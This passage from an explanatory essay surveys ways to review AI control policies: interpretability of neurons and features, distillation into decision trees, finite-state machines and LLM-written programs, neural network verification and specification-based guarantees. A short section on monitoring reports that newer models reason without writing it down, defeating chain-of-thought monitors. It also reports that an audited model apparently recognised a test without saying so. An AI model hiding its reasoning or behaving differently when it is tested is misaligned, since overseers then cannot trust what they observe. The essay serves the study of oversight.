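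The features can leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's numbers with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The language model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. These figures are two years old. A list of features also doesn't explain how the features interact. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits made from such features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that some features never become active, some duplicate others, and the list can change if training starts from different random numbers, so a reviewer would want to know which of several lists describes the network.

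Parameter decomposition applies the same principle to a network's weights. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that splits the weights into components that add up to the original. It optimizes for simple components and for needing only a few of them on any one input. If a network had 1,000 components and an input needed ten, 78 bits would be enough to identify them. Someone would still have to work out what each component does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also ask whether a learned decomposition reflects the network's computation or just the pressure to produce a short description.

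That pressure can produce a wrong explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a relative of the autoencoder that stands in for several layers at once, using a small logical network whose workings were known. The stand-in could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still give matching results. For example, if a network computes B from A and then C from B, a stand-in might compute both B and C directly from A. A reader would then wrongly conclude that interfering with B has no effect on C.

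### Reading the neurons after all

Several researchers now argue that neurons are less tangled than superposition implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, so the autoencoder may be unnecessary.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and disputes the original evidence. The most famous neuron with several meanings, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, came from an early image network called InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer made sense. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes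 and found that neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars, where a large network had several neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, since the small networks should then have been the most confusing.

In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when active in a given direction, positive or negative. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job. He works for Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and has an interest in the answer.

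Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test doesn't establish that people can predict the neurons as well, because only language models read the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

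A neuron that seems to have several meanings may have only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. The answer to both is "John", and the neuron makes that word more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neuron 1 in the robot example does something similar, raising the readings for both the spill and the lift whenever either event occurs, but this kind of sharing appears to be uncommon in the models studied.

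This is good news for reading a network's parts, and it weakens the claim that superposition makes opacity unavoidable. But knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to know what the policy will do. Even if every neuron had a correct one-line description, reading a million of them at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the reader would have to consider neurons in combination.

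### Translating activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had the best-known programme for explaining networks completely, has moved away from decomposing models into parts and describing how all the parts interact (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now prefers research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

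Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes while it works on a problem, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Monitors therefore need access to the model's internal activity, and translating that activity into text has proved easier than explaining the whole mechanism.

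*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make a network's internal numbers readable. The method trains two copies of a language model, one to turn a list of these numbers into a written description and the other to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

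A description of 100 words or word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, holds at most about 1,700 bits. A list of 5,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each takes 80,000 bits, so the description can't include everything in the list. The second model can use what it has learned about typical activity to fill in some of what is missing, but a reader of the description can't.

The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A false detail may go unpenalised if the second model ignores it, and in principle the two models could use ordinary words in an unusual sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so, and the other methods supported this. AI agents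 with access to such descriptions were also better at identifying what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, but any one sentence may be wrong. Readers may miss such errors, as participants in the rescue-team experiment of Zhang and colleagues missed the false statements in their explanations.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal activity makes more likely in its later output. It estimates this by averaging over many positions in many texts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions are so noisy that they distort the average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy positions and filters out spurious words afterwards. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present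 this as an early result.

Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The tools also translate a model's activity at only one moment of one run, so a reviewer who wants to know what the model would do in a rare situation has to create that situation first.

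## Rewriting a policy as a tree, a program or written instructions

Engineers can replace a network with a decision tree or program that does the same job in a form people can read. Reviewers then read the policy the machine will follow, so they don't have to check whether an explanation matches the network's calculations. But the replacement may perform worse than the network, and it may still be too long to review.

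### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation means training a second, usually simpler, policy to copy the first. Distilling a network into a tree by fitting the tree to records of the network's behavior often fails, because the tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited. For example, if a network always keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor, the records contain no examples of how to get away from a wall.

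Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that lets the tree act during training. It extends an older method, DAgger, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the task and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
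4. Run the network on each of those states, and add its choices to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the network expects after action a in state s. The weight of a state is

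w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the pole is upright, pushing left might be worth 199 and pushing right 198, so the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might be worth 150 and the wrong one 0, so the weight is 150.

Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an example that works like a corridor, with a large prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left differs from the best policy only at the door, but it wins nothing. Another copy, which always walks right, wins nearly as much as the best policy even though it disagrees with it almost everywhere. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the worse copy higher, while weighting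 the states ranks the two correctly.

The weights also make the trees much smaller. For a perfect score at the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967. These are VIPER's results on four tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
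| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart's tree has one test and two actions, so anyone can understand it at a glance. The half-cheetah's tree would take 27 hours to read at ten seconds per node.

The tree for simplified Pong, which Bastani and colleagues copied from a network of 600 neurons, never lost in ordinary play. But a program that checks every possible starting position found one near the edge of the screen where the paddle wavers and can miss the ball. The original network handled this case correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers examined the failure, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. The checker then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. As with Shapiro's chess program, a machine found the fault, which was easy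 to fix because the policy was in a readable form.

### Growing a tree without a teacher

A copy is rarely better than its teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that the copy does badly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that even when VIPER's trees perform well, they are larger than they need to be for that performance.

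Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree directly on the task. The usual training method for networks relies on small changes to the weights having small effects. It doesn't work on a tree, because changing one test can redirect a whole region of states. Their method starts with a single leaf that picks every action with equal probability. Each round runs the current policy for 10,000 steps and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The method raises the probabilities of the good actions, lowers those of the bad ones, and fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. The new tree replaces the old one if it performs better. After 1,500 rounds, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

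Vos and Verwer compared this method, VIPER and two kinds of network on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. In four tasks, one of the trees beat both networks, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In a task that involves crossing a dangerous three-dimensional grid, VIPER's teacher and tree both scored 0, while the directly trained tree scored 49 and the better network 53. Trees did worse at swinging a hanging pole upright and balancing it, where the best tree scored 444 and the best network 599.

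The number of leaves a tree needs depends heavily on the task. Four were enough to balance a pole that starts upright, and 16 were enough for a simple pendulum, but swinging up the pole took between 64 and 128. Vos and Verwer could put the four-leaf tree into words. For example, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart should move left to get back under it. They describe a swing-up tree with a limit of 32 leaves as "possibly too large to interpret exactly", but they could still read parts of it. Its first tests check whether the cart is far to the left, far to the right or near the centre. The branches for the two sides mirror each other, as they should, though training did not require this. They did not analyse the branch for the centre, which handles most of the balancing.

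### Where small trees match the network

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison so far in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled existing networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including linear formulas, very small networks and trees with 4 to 128 nodes. Some trees were oblique, meaning that each test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a constant.

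| Tasks | Numbers describing a state | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as the cart and pole | 2–24 | 35,000 | Copies almost always matched the network |
| MuJoCo simulated robots | 8–17 | 5,000 | Copies fell short on average, but some solved half-cheetah |
| Atari games, with objects listed | 20–452 | 400 | Copies fell short on average. Some solved Pong, but none solved Seaquest |

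A policy counted as solving a task if it reached a set score, which was 3,000 for half-cheetah, 14 for Pong and 2,000 for Seaquest. Seaquest is a submarine game with 18 actions and 180 numbers per state. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of simplicity and reward in Pong, but a small network did in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

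Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves. The trees matched their teacher networks at swimming (355 each) and came close at balancing a pole (488 against 500). In one version of LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better. But the trees scored much lower than their teachers at controlling a half-cheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and a walking robot (1,815 against 3,917). Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree had come within 5% of its teacher, but that teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. A tree may therefore seem to match a network's performance only because that particular network is weak.

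Ringer and Tokic then shortened their trees. Merging two neighbouring leaves that have the same action does not change the policy. Further cuts change it, so their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the shorter tree to check whether the reward has dropped too far. If it has, the method restores the nodes and removes half as many. This reduced the tree for the cart and pole to six leaves with no loss of performance. In a version of LunarLander with finer control, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, one with 126 leaves scored 164, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

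This kind of pruning makes a tree easier to review, but it may remove the branches that most need reviewing for safety. The least visited branches handle rare situations, and if an emergency never comes up in the test runs, removing the branch that handles it doesn't lower the reward in those runs.

### Does a smaller tree mean better understanding?

None of these comparisons tested whether people understood the trees. Ringer and Tokic count leaves. Kohler and colleagues write every policy out as plain Python, with no loops or library functions, and measure its size in bytes and the time it takes to choose an action. They use size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, and time to estimate the effort of working out one decision. The two measures can rank policies differently, because a large tree is quick to use if each path is short, while a small network may take fewer bytes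 but needs all its arithmetic for every decision. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations.

In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) state their assumption that smaller trees are easier to understand. They base it partly on a case in which chess experts couldn't understand an early machine-made tree. The chess research doesn't fully support the assumption, since Shapiro's readable hierarchy had more nodes than the unstructured trees. Ringer and Tokic also concede that a larger tree may be easier to read if its tests are clearer.

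A single change can sometimes make a tree both smaller and clearer. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, looked at a hand-written program for LunarLander that first calculates two quantities, roughly how far to turn and how hard to hover, and then uses them to pick an action. An ordinary tree for this program has to repeat the same tests in several branches. Letting the tree define such quantities removes the repetition, but a reader then has to understand what they mean.

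Size is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two trees is easier to understand when both use the same familiar tests, or when one has six leaves and the other a thousand. It is little help in comparing a 60-leaf tree with a 90-leaf tree that uses different tests.

Ding and colleagues also found that trees copied from the same network can differ markedly between runs in their structure and in which inputs seem to matter. This is a serious problem if the tree is meant to explain the network, because two reviewers could receive different explanations. If the tree replaces the network, reviewers only need to review the tree that will run, and they can also edit it. Roth and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner goes on a diet and changes the relevant part of the robot's policy in its settings.

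### Mazes where the best policy is a shallow tree

For some tasks, a shallow tree can be optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that, for a maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, some tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) always takes the shortest route to the goal. In two or three dimensions, this depth grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

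In two dimensions, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the maze and draws two lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangular cells. From any position, some shortest route goes first to a corner of the current cell and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. The tree only has to find the robot's cell and choose the corner that gives the shortest total distance to the goal.

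With 1,000 obstacles, there are up to 2,001 lines in each direction. Each test can rule out half of the remaining lines, so 11 tests find the robot's column and another 11 find its row. Three comparisons then pick the best of the four corners, for a total of about 25 tests.

A reader could easily follow one such decision, but there may be four million cells, each with its own distances to compare, so nobody could read the whole tree. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, and Kohler and colleagues ask how they can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The theorem shows that a policy can be limited to short decisions without losing performance, but it doesn't show the same for policies that a person can read as a whole. The 2^d term also matters in higher dimensions, since it is about a million with 20 dimensions.

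### Extracting a finite-state machine

An ordinary decision tree can't replace a recurrent network that needs its memory, because the tree uses only the current observation. A finite-state machine can replace such a network because it has a fixed list of memory states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each observation. For example, a machine with five states could replace the counter that the office robot uses to time its mailbox checks. The machine moves up one state for each step the robot spends outside the mailroom, until it reaches the last state, whose action is to go back and check. It returns to the first state when the robot is in the mailroom.

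In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract finite-state machines from trained networks. They train a small extra network to encode the policy's memory as a few values, each −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the original memory from them. A second network does the same for the observations. They insert both networks into the policy, retrain it slightly if its performance drops, and record which combinations of values occur and which follow which. Finally, a standard algorithm merges states that behave identically.

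With B such units, there are at most 3^B memory states (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023). For 64 units, that is about 3 × 10^30, but a policy may use very few of them. Koul and colleagues tested the method on a problem where the agent has to name, at every step, which of four hidden modes is active. The agent's observations are informative only at certain moments, so it has to count the steps in between. In three of four attempts, the method recovered the smallest correct machine, which has 10 states and 4 observation symbols. The other attempt produced a machine with 50 states that was right 98% of the time.

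For Atari Pong, the extracted policy used 373 memory states, which merged into three, one for each action, with 10 observation symbols. The reduced policy still played perfectly. Each symbol led to the same state whatever came before, so the network didn't need its memory. The extracted policy for a bowling game had 33 states and only one symbol, which means that it ignored the screen and played a fixed series of moves, then repeated a loop. A reviewer would want to know that, and Koul and colleagues note that it isn't obvious from watching the game.

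The method did less well in Breakout, where the score fell from 773 to at best 423. After clearing the first screen, the player has to press a button to continue, and the extracted policy never pressed it. That moment was too rare in the training data for the extra networks to preserve the button press.

Even the three-state machine for Pong is not fully readable. It specifies how to respond to each of 10 symbols, but a network turns the screen into those symbols, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what any of them meant.

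### Programs written by language models

A program can be much shorter than a tree because it can use arithmetic, loops and named quantities. Programs that control machines were hard to find automatically until recently, but language models can now write, test and revise them. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports Python programs that play Atari games competitively with trained networks after far less training.

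In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) give a language model a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and speeds. The model writes a program, receives a record of how the program played, and revises it, up to 20 times. One of its programs for Pong moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and lost with a score of −8. Because the paddle kept arriving late, the model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, which is roughly where the ball would be five steps later. The new version also stopped the paddle within 4 pixels of the target instead of 8, and it scored +18.

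Anyone who can read a little Python and has played Pong could judge whether this change makes sense. The programs also seem to be short. Each call to the model used about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on average, including the instructions and the record of play, so a typical program can hardly be longer than a few pages.

The programs outscored a standard network trained for 20 million steps in three of six Atari games and lost to it in the other three, although most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. Each program's score is from its best episode, which is a generous measure. The programs took 11 millionths of a second to choose an action, compared with 77 for the network. Revisions often made a program worse, so Ahmed and colleagues had to keep a copy of the best version.

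For simulated robots, the programs are harder to read. The language model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as the speed of a joint or the phase of a stride, and an automatic search finds the numbers that combine them into motor commands:

action = W × quantities.

If a robot has six motors and the program uses 20 quantities, W contains 120 numbers. A reader can understand each quantity but would struggle to predict the robot's movements from W.

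In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write complete policies as programs for 16 single-player text games. The programs averaged 0.870 out of 1, slightly more than the 0.844 of GPT-5.2, a much larger model that used extended reasoning to choose every move itself. But GPT-5.2 scored higher in five games and the programs in only three, with ties in the other eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing. Lou and colleagues didn't attempt this for two-player games, where a policy often has to predict an opponent's replies and would need to search.

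A reviewer also needs to know what data and functions a program relies on. The policies in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) can read the entire state of a simulated world and call ready-made functions. A line such as "take the shortest path to the nearest apple" is clear to most readers, but it is short only because it calls a pathfinding function that somebody else wrote.

Comments can mislead too. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), researchers can ask the language model to add detailed comments and a description of its strategy. These don't affect how the program runs, so they can describe a sensible strategy while the code does something else. The remedy, as with any program, is to read the code itself. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) runs automatic checks on each program before using it, including a short trial run. These catch programs that break, but not programs that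 work well while doing something reviewers would reject.

These papers measure how well the programs play but don't test whether people can find faults in them. The likely reviewers are programmers who know the task, a much larger group than the people who can analyse a network's weights.

### Networks hidden in the inputs

Many of the readable policies above don't take raw sensor data as input. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Atari Pong uses seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed, which other software extracts from the image. In the Atari experiments of Kohler and colleagues and of Ahmed and colleagues, a package called OCAtari supplies a list of the objects.

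Outside a video game, a neural network usually has to find the objects that the rules refer to. Suppose a delivery robot follows the rule "if a person is within two metres, stop". The rule is clear, but whether the robot stops depends on whether the network recognises a person who is crouching or carrying a large box, and a reviewer can't tell from the rule how often the network will miss someone. If it misses a person in one camera image out of 1,000, and the camera takes ten images per second, a robot surrounded by people will miss one every 100 seconds on average.

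In the extreme case, a tree's only test could be "does the network output 'go'?" That tree has just two leaves, but it does not explain the policy. The test is like the made-up word "zig", with a network as its definition. Most real cases fall between this tree and one that tests raw measurements.

Still, moving the opaque part into the inputs can make review easier. Engineers can test an object detector on labelled images without knowing anything about the policy, because there is a correct answer to where the ball is, but usually not to what the robot should do next. Bastani and colleagues consider named inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a system's behaviour need them anyway. A policy can also allow for the detector's mistakes. For example, some of Ahmed and colleagues' programs gained rules for what to do when an object disappears from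 the list.

This argument works for inputs that people can name and check, but not for the symbols in Koul and colleagues' machines, because nobody knows what a correct symbol would be.

A small network can also be hard to read. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fit a decision tree to each neuron in small robot controllers to describe when that neuron is active. They point out that even a few neurons can be hard to interpret if several of them jointly produce one behaviour.

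### Instructions and the model that carries them out

The most readable policy might be a page of ordinary prose. The office robot's instructions could be: "Bring coffee when someone asks for it. Check the mail every few minutes. Don't get in people's way." A language model would use the page and a description of the situation to choose the next action. Everyone in the office could review the page and suggest changes.

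But the page leaves most decisions open, such as whether waiting beside a door counts as getting in the way, or whether coffee matters more than mail. The language model makes these decisions each time they arise, in ways that depend on its weights, so the model is part of the policy's representation. A page of 2,000 characters takes up 2 kilobytes, while a model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so the page is about a hundred-millionth of the whole.

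In Lou and colleagues' experiments, the same prompt produced different results depending on the model and its settings. On the 16 single-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.673 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.707. The difference was greater for GPT-5.2, which scored 0.635 without extended reasoning and 0.844 with it, so changing that setting changed the policy considerably. An approval of written instructions should therefore name the model, its version and its settings, and should lapse when any of them changes.

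A language model may not follow even a clear rule. Lou and colleagues report that in a 2025 chess competition between language models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. The rules of chess are unambiguous, and the model could apparently recite them.

A Python program also needs something to carry it out, but the Python interpreter follows published rules and does the same thing every time, so a programmer can work out from the text what will happen. Managers can approve vague written instructions without knowing how their employees' brains work, because managers and staff share a great deal of experience and staff usually ask when they are unsure. Language models have learned from human writing and share some of that background, so a reviewer can learn something about what a model will do by reading its instructions. Experiments are needed to find out how much, like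 the tests of whether people can predict an agent's next action.

A policy can also combine a program with a language model. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks whether a move is legal. When the model proposes an illegal move, the program rejects it and the model tries again. In tests on 145 games, the finished programs allowed no illegal moves, and the model's average on the 16 single-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745. A reviewer can read the checking program and know which moves it will block, but the choice among the legal moves still comes from the model's weights, which the reviewer has not read.

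## Approving a plan without reading all of it

Reviewers may not need to read a whole policy. They could accept a machine-checked proof about it, approve limits on what it may do, read a few of its branches, judge a debate about it between two AI systems, or test it. In each case they read something much shorter than the policy, and what they can conclude depends on what the shorter material leaves out.

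### Proofs about one decision

A certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a policy has a stated property. For a neural network, the property is usually a limit on the output for every input in some range. A program can work out such a limit layer by layer, by calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could take.

Suppose a robot in a corridor measures its distance x from the centre line, from −1 metre on the left to 1 metre on the right. A tiny network decides how much it should slow down:

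relu(x) + relu(−x).

The reviewers want a proof that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, which only proves that the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both units to reach 1 together, although the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. The second unit is 0 when x is at least 0, and the first is 0 when x is below 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

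The program can also carry formulas through the network instead of single numbers. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these formulas, x cancels out and the limit is 1, without splitting anything. In larger networks the formulas are loose too, so the program splits cases wherever its limits aren't tight enough and tries again.

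Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that do this. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with case splitting. Some of the contest's networks show what sizes researchers now attempt:

| Network | Weights and biases | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the answer |
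| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel don't change the answer |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Outputs stay within limits for a range of encounters |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled system stays safe over time |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state |

A network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any program proved its properties. The largest network size also hasn't grown in four years, since the big image classifier has been a benchmark since 2022. Interest has grown, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and the 2026 report lists 13 tools. Transformers, the design behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The people who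 proposed the transformer benchmark deliberately made its networks shallow and narrow, and a language model with 100 billion weights is more than a million times larger.

A "proved" verdict in the contest is also weaker than a certificate that anyone can check. If two programs disagree, the organisers count the property as proved unless the program that reports a violation produces an input that causes it. Most of the methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues now rerun every reported violation on fixed software, but they concede that verdicts very close to a limit can still depend on rounding.

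### Proofs about a whole course of action

Unlike an image classifier, a machine that acts changes its own next input, so a proof about its behaviour over time also needs a model of how the world responds. With that model, a program can calculate every state the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation has to include some extra states to avoid missing any possible ones, and the excess builds up. If each step makes the calculated range of positions an extra 10% too wide, the range is about 117 times its true width after 50 steps.

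Engineers can avoid this build-up by finding a function V that measures how far the system is from its target. They then prove that V falls at every step from anywhere in a region around the target. If V starts below 10 and never rises, it stays below 10, so a proof about single steps limits how far the system can stray over the whole run.

The drone benchmark uses this method. Its model of the drone's motion is itself a small network, trained to approximate the real equations. The proof therefore covers this approximate model, and someone has to establish separately how closely the real drone matches it.

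Proofs about single decisions can't stand in for this, since the collision-avoidance networks passed most such checks and still steered aircraft into collisions.

### Reviewing a specification instead of a policy

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. The proposal has three components. A world model describes how the surroundings respond to the system, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier establishes a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification under that model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every possible effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

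The policy can then be an unreadable network, because people review the specification and the world model. Instead of reading plans, as in Drexler's scheme, they read a description of what any acceptable plan must achieve.

Suppose a delivery robot must never hit a person while it is moving. The world model assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second. The robot notices anyone within 3 metres and stops within one second, rolling half a metre. In that second, the person and the robot together cover at most 2.5 metres, so we can prove that the robot stops in time. But a child running at 4 metres per second covers the full 3 metres before the robot has stopped, so the robot can hit the child even though the proof contains no mistake.

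Specifications can be wrong too, even in mathematics, where people know exactly what they want to prove. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. An instruction such as "don't get in people's way" has no agreed formal version to compare a specification with, so errors in specifying it would be harder to notice.

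The specification may also be long. One for a hospital robot might have to define harm, privacy and consent, with exceptions for emergencies, and its world model would have to cover patients, visitors and staff. If engineers train a network to serve as the world model, as they did for the drone, the reviewers have a second network they can't read. And a short specification doesn't help if nobody can prove that the network meets it. "Never lose from a winning position" is a clear requirement for a chess network, but nobody has a practical way of proving it for a network of 270 million weights.

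Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Approving a policy by proof instead of reading all of it is still promising when the specification is much shorter than the policy and people already agree on the specification.

### What machine-written proofs now cover

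People don't have to read a proof if they understand the statement it proves and trust the program that checks it. Novaknown reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof checker Lean, that no human has read it, and that six checkers accepted it. Reading one line per second would take about 200 days without sleep. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, and people have verified the checker, which is a small program.

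Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this to ordinary software in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started with libraries that already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the programs cannot fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

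The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). An entry point is a place where a test calls the library, and the guarantee does not cover code that the tests never reach. The world model is a formal description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long, while Keles (2026) says a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

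This is a great advance, since such proofs used to take experts years, but it suits ordinary code better than policies. The requirement that "the program exits normally" is easy to state but would be nearly worthless for a neural network, which almost always returns some action. Reviewers worry that the action will be a bad one. The closest equivalent in software is a logic bug, where a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write down the implicit rule before anyone can prove that a program obeys it.

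Faults can also lie in the software that a proved program runs on, which the proof does not cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean. The kirancodes.me post *log who watches the watchers* reports that testing this version with generated inputs revealed a memory bug in the Lean runtime.

### Short proofs and understanding

Checking a network's behaviour on every possible input may be far too slow unless someone knows how the network works. To measure this, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

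The researchers worked out the mechanism. The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1 in the number, and then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The largest therefore usually wins. Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the computation needed to check it:

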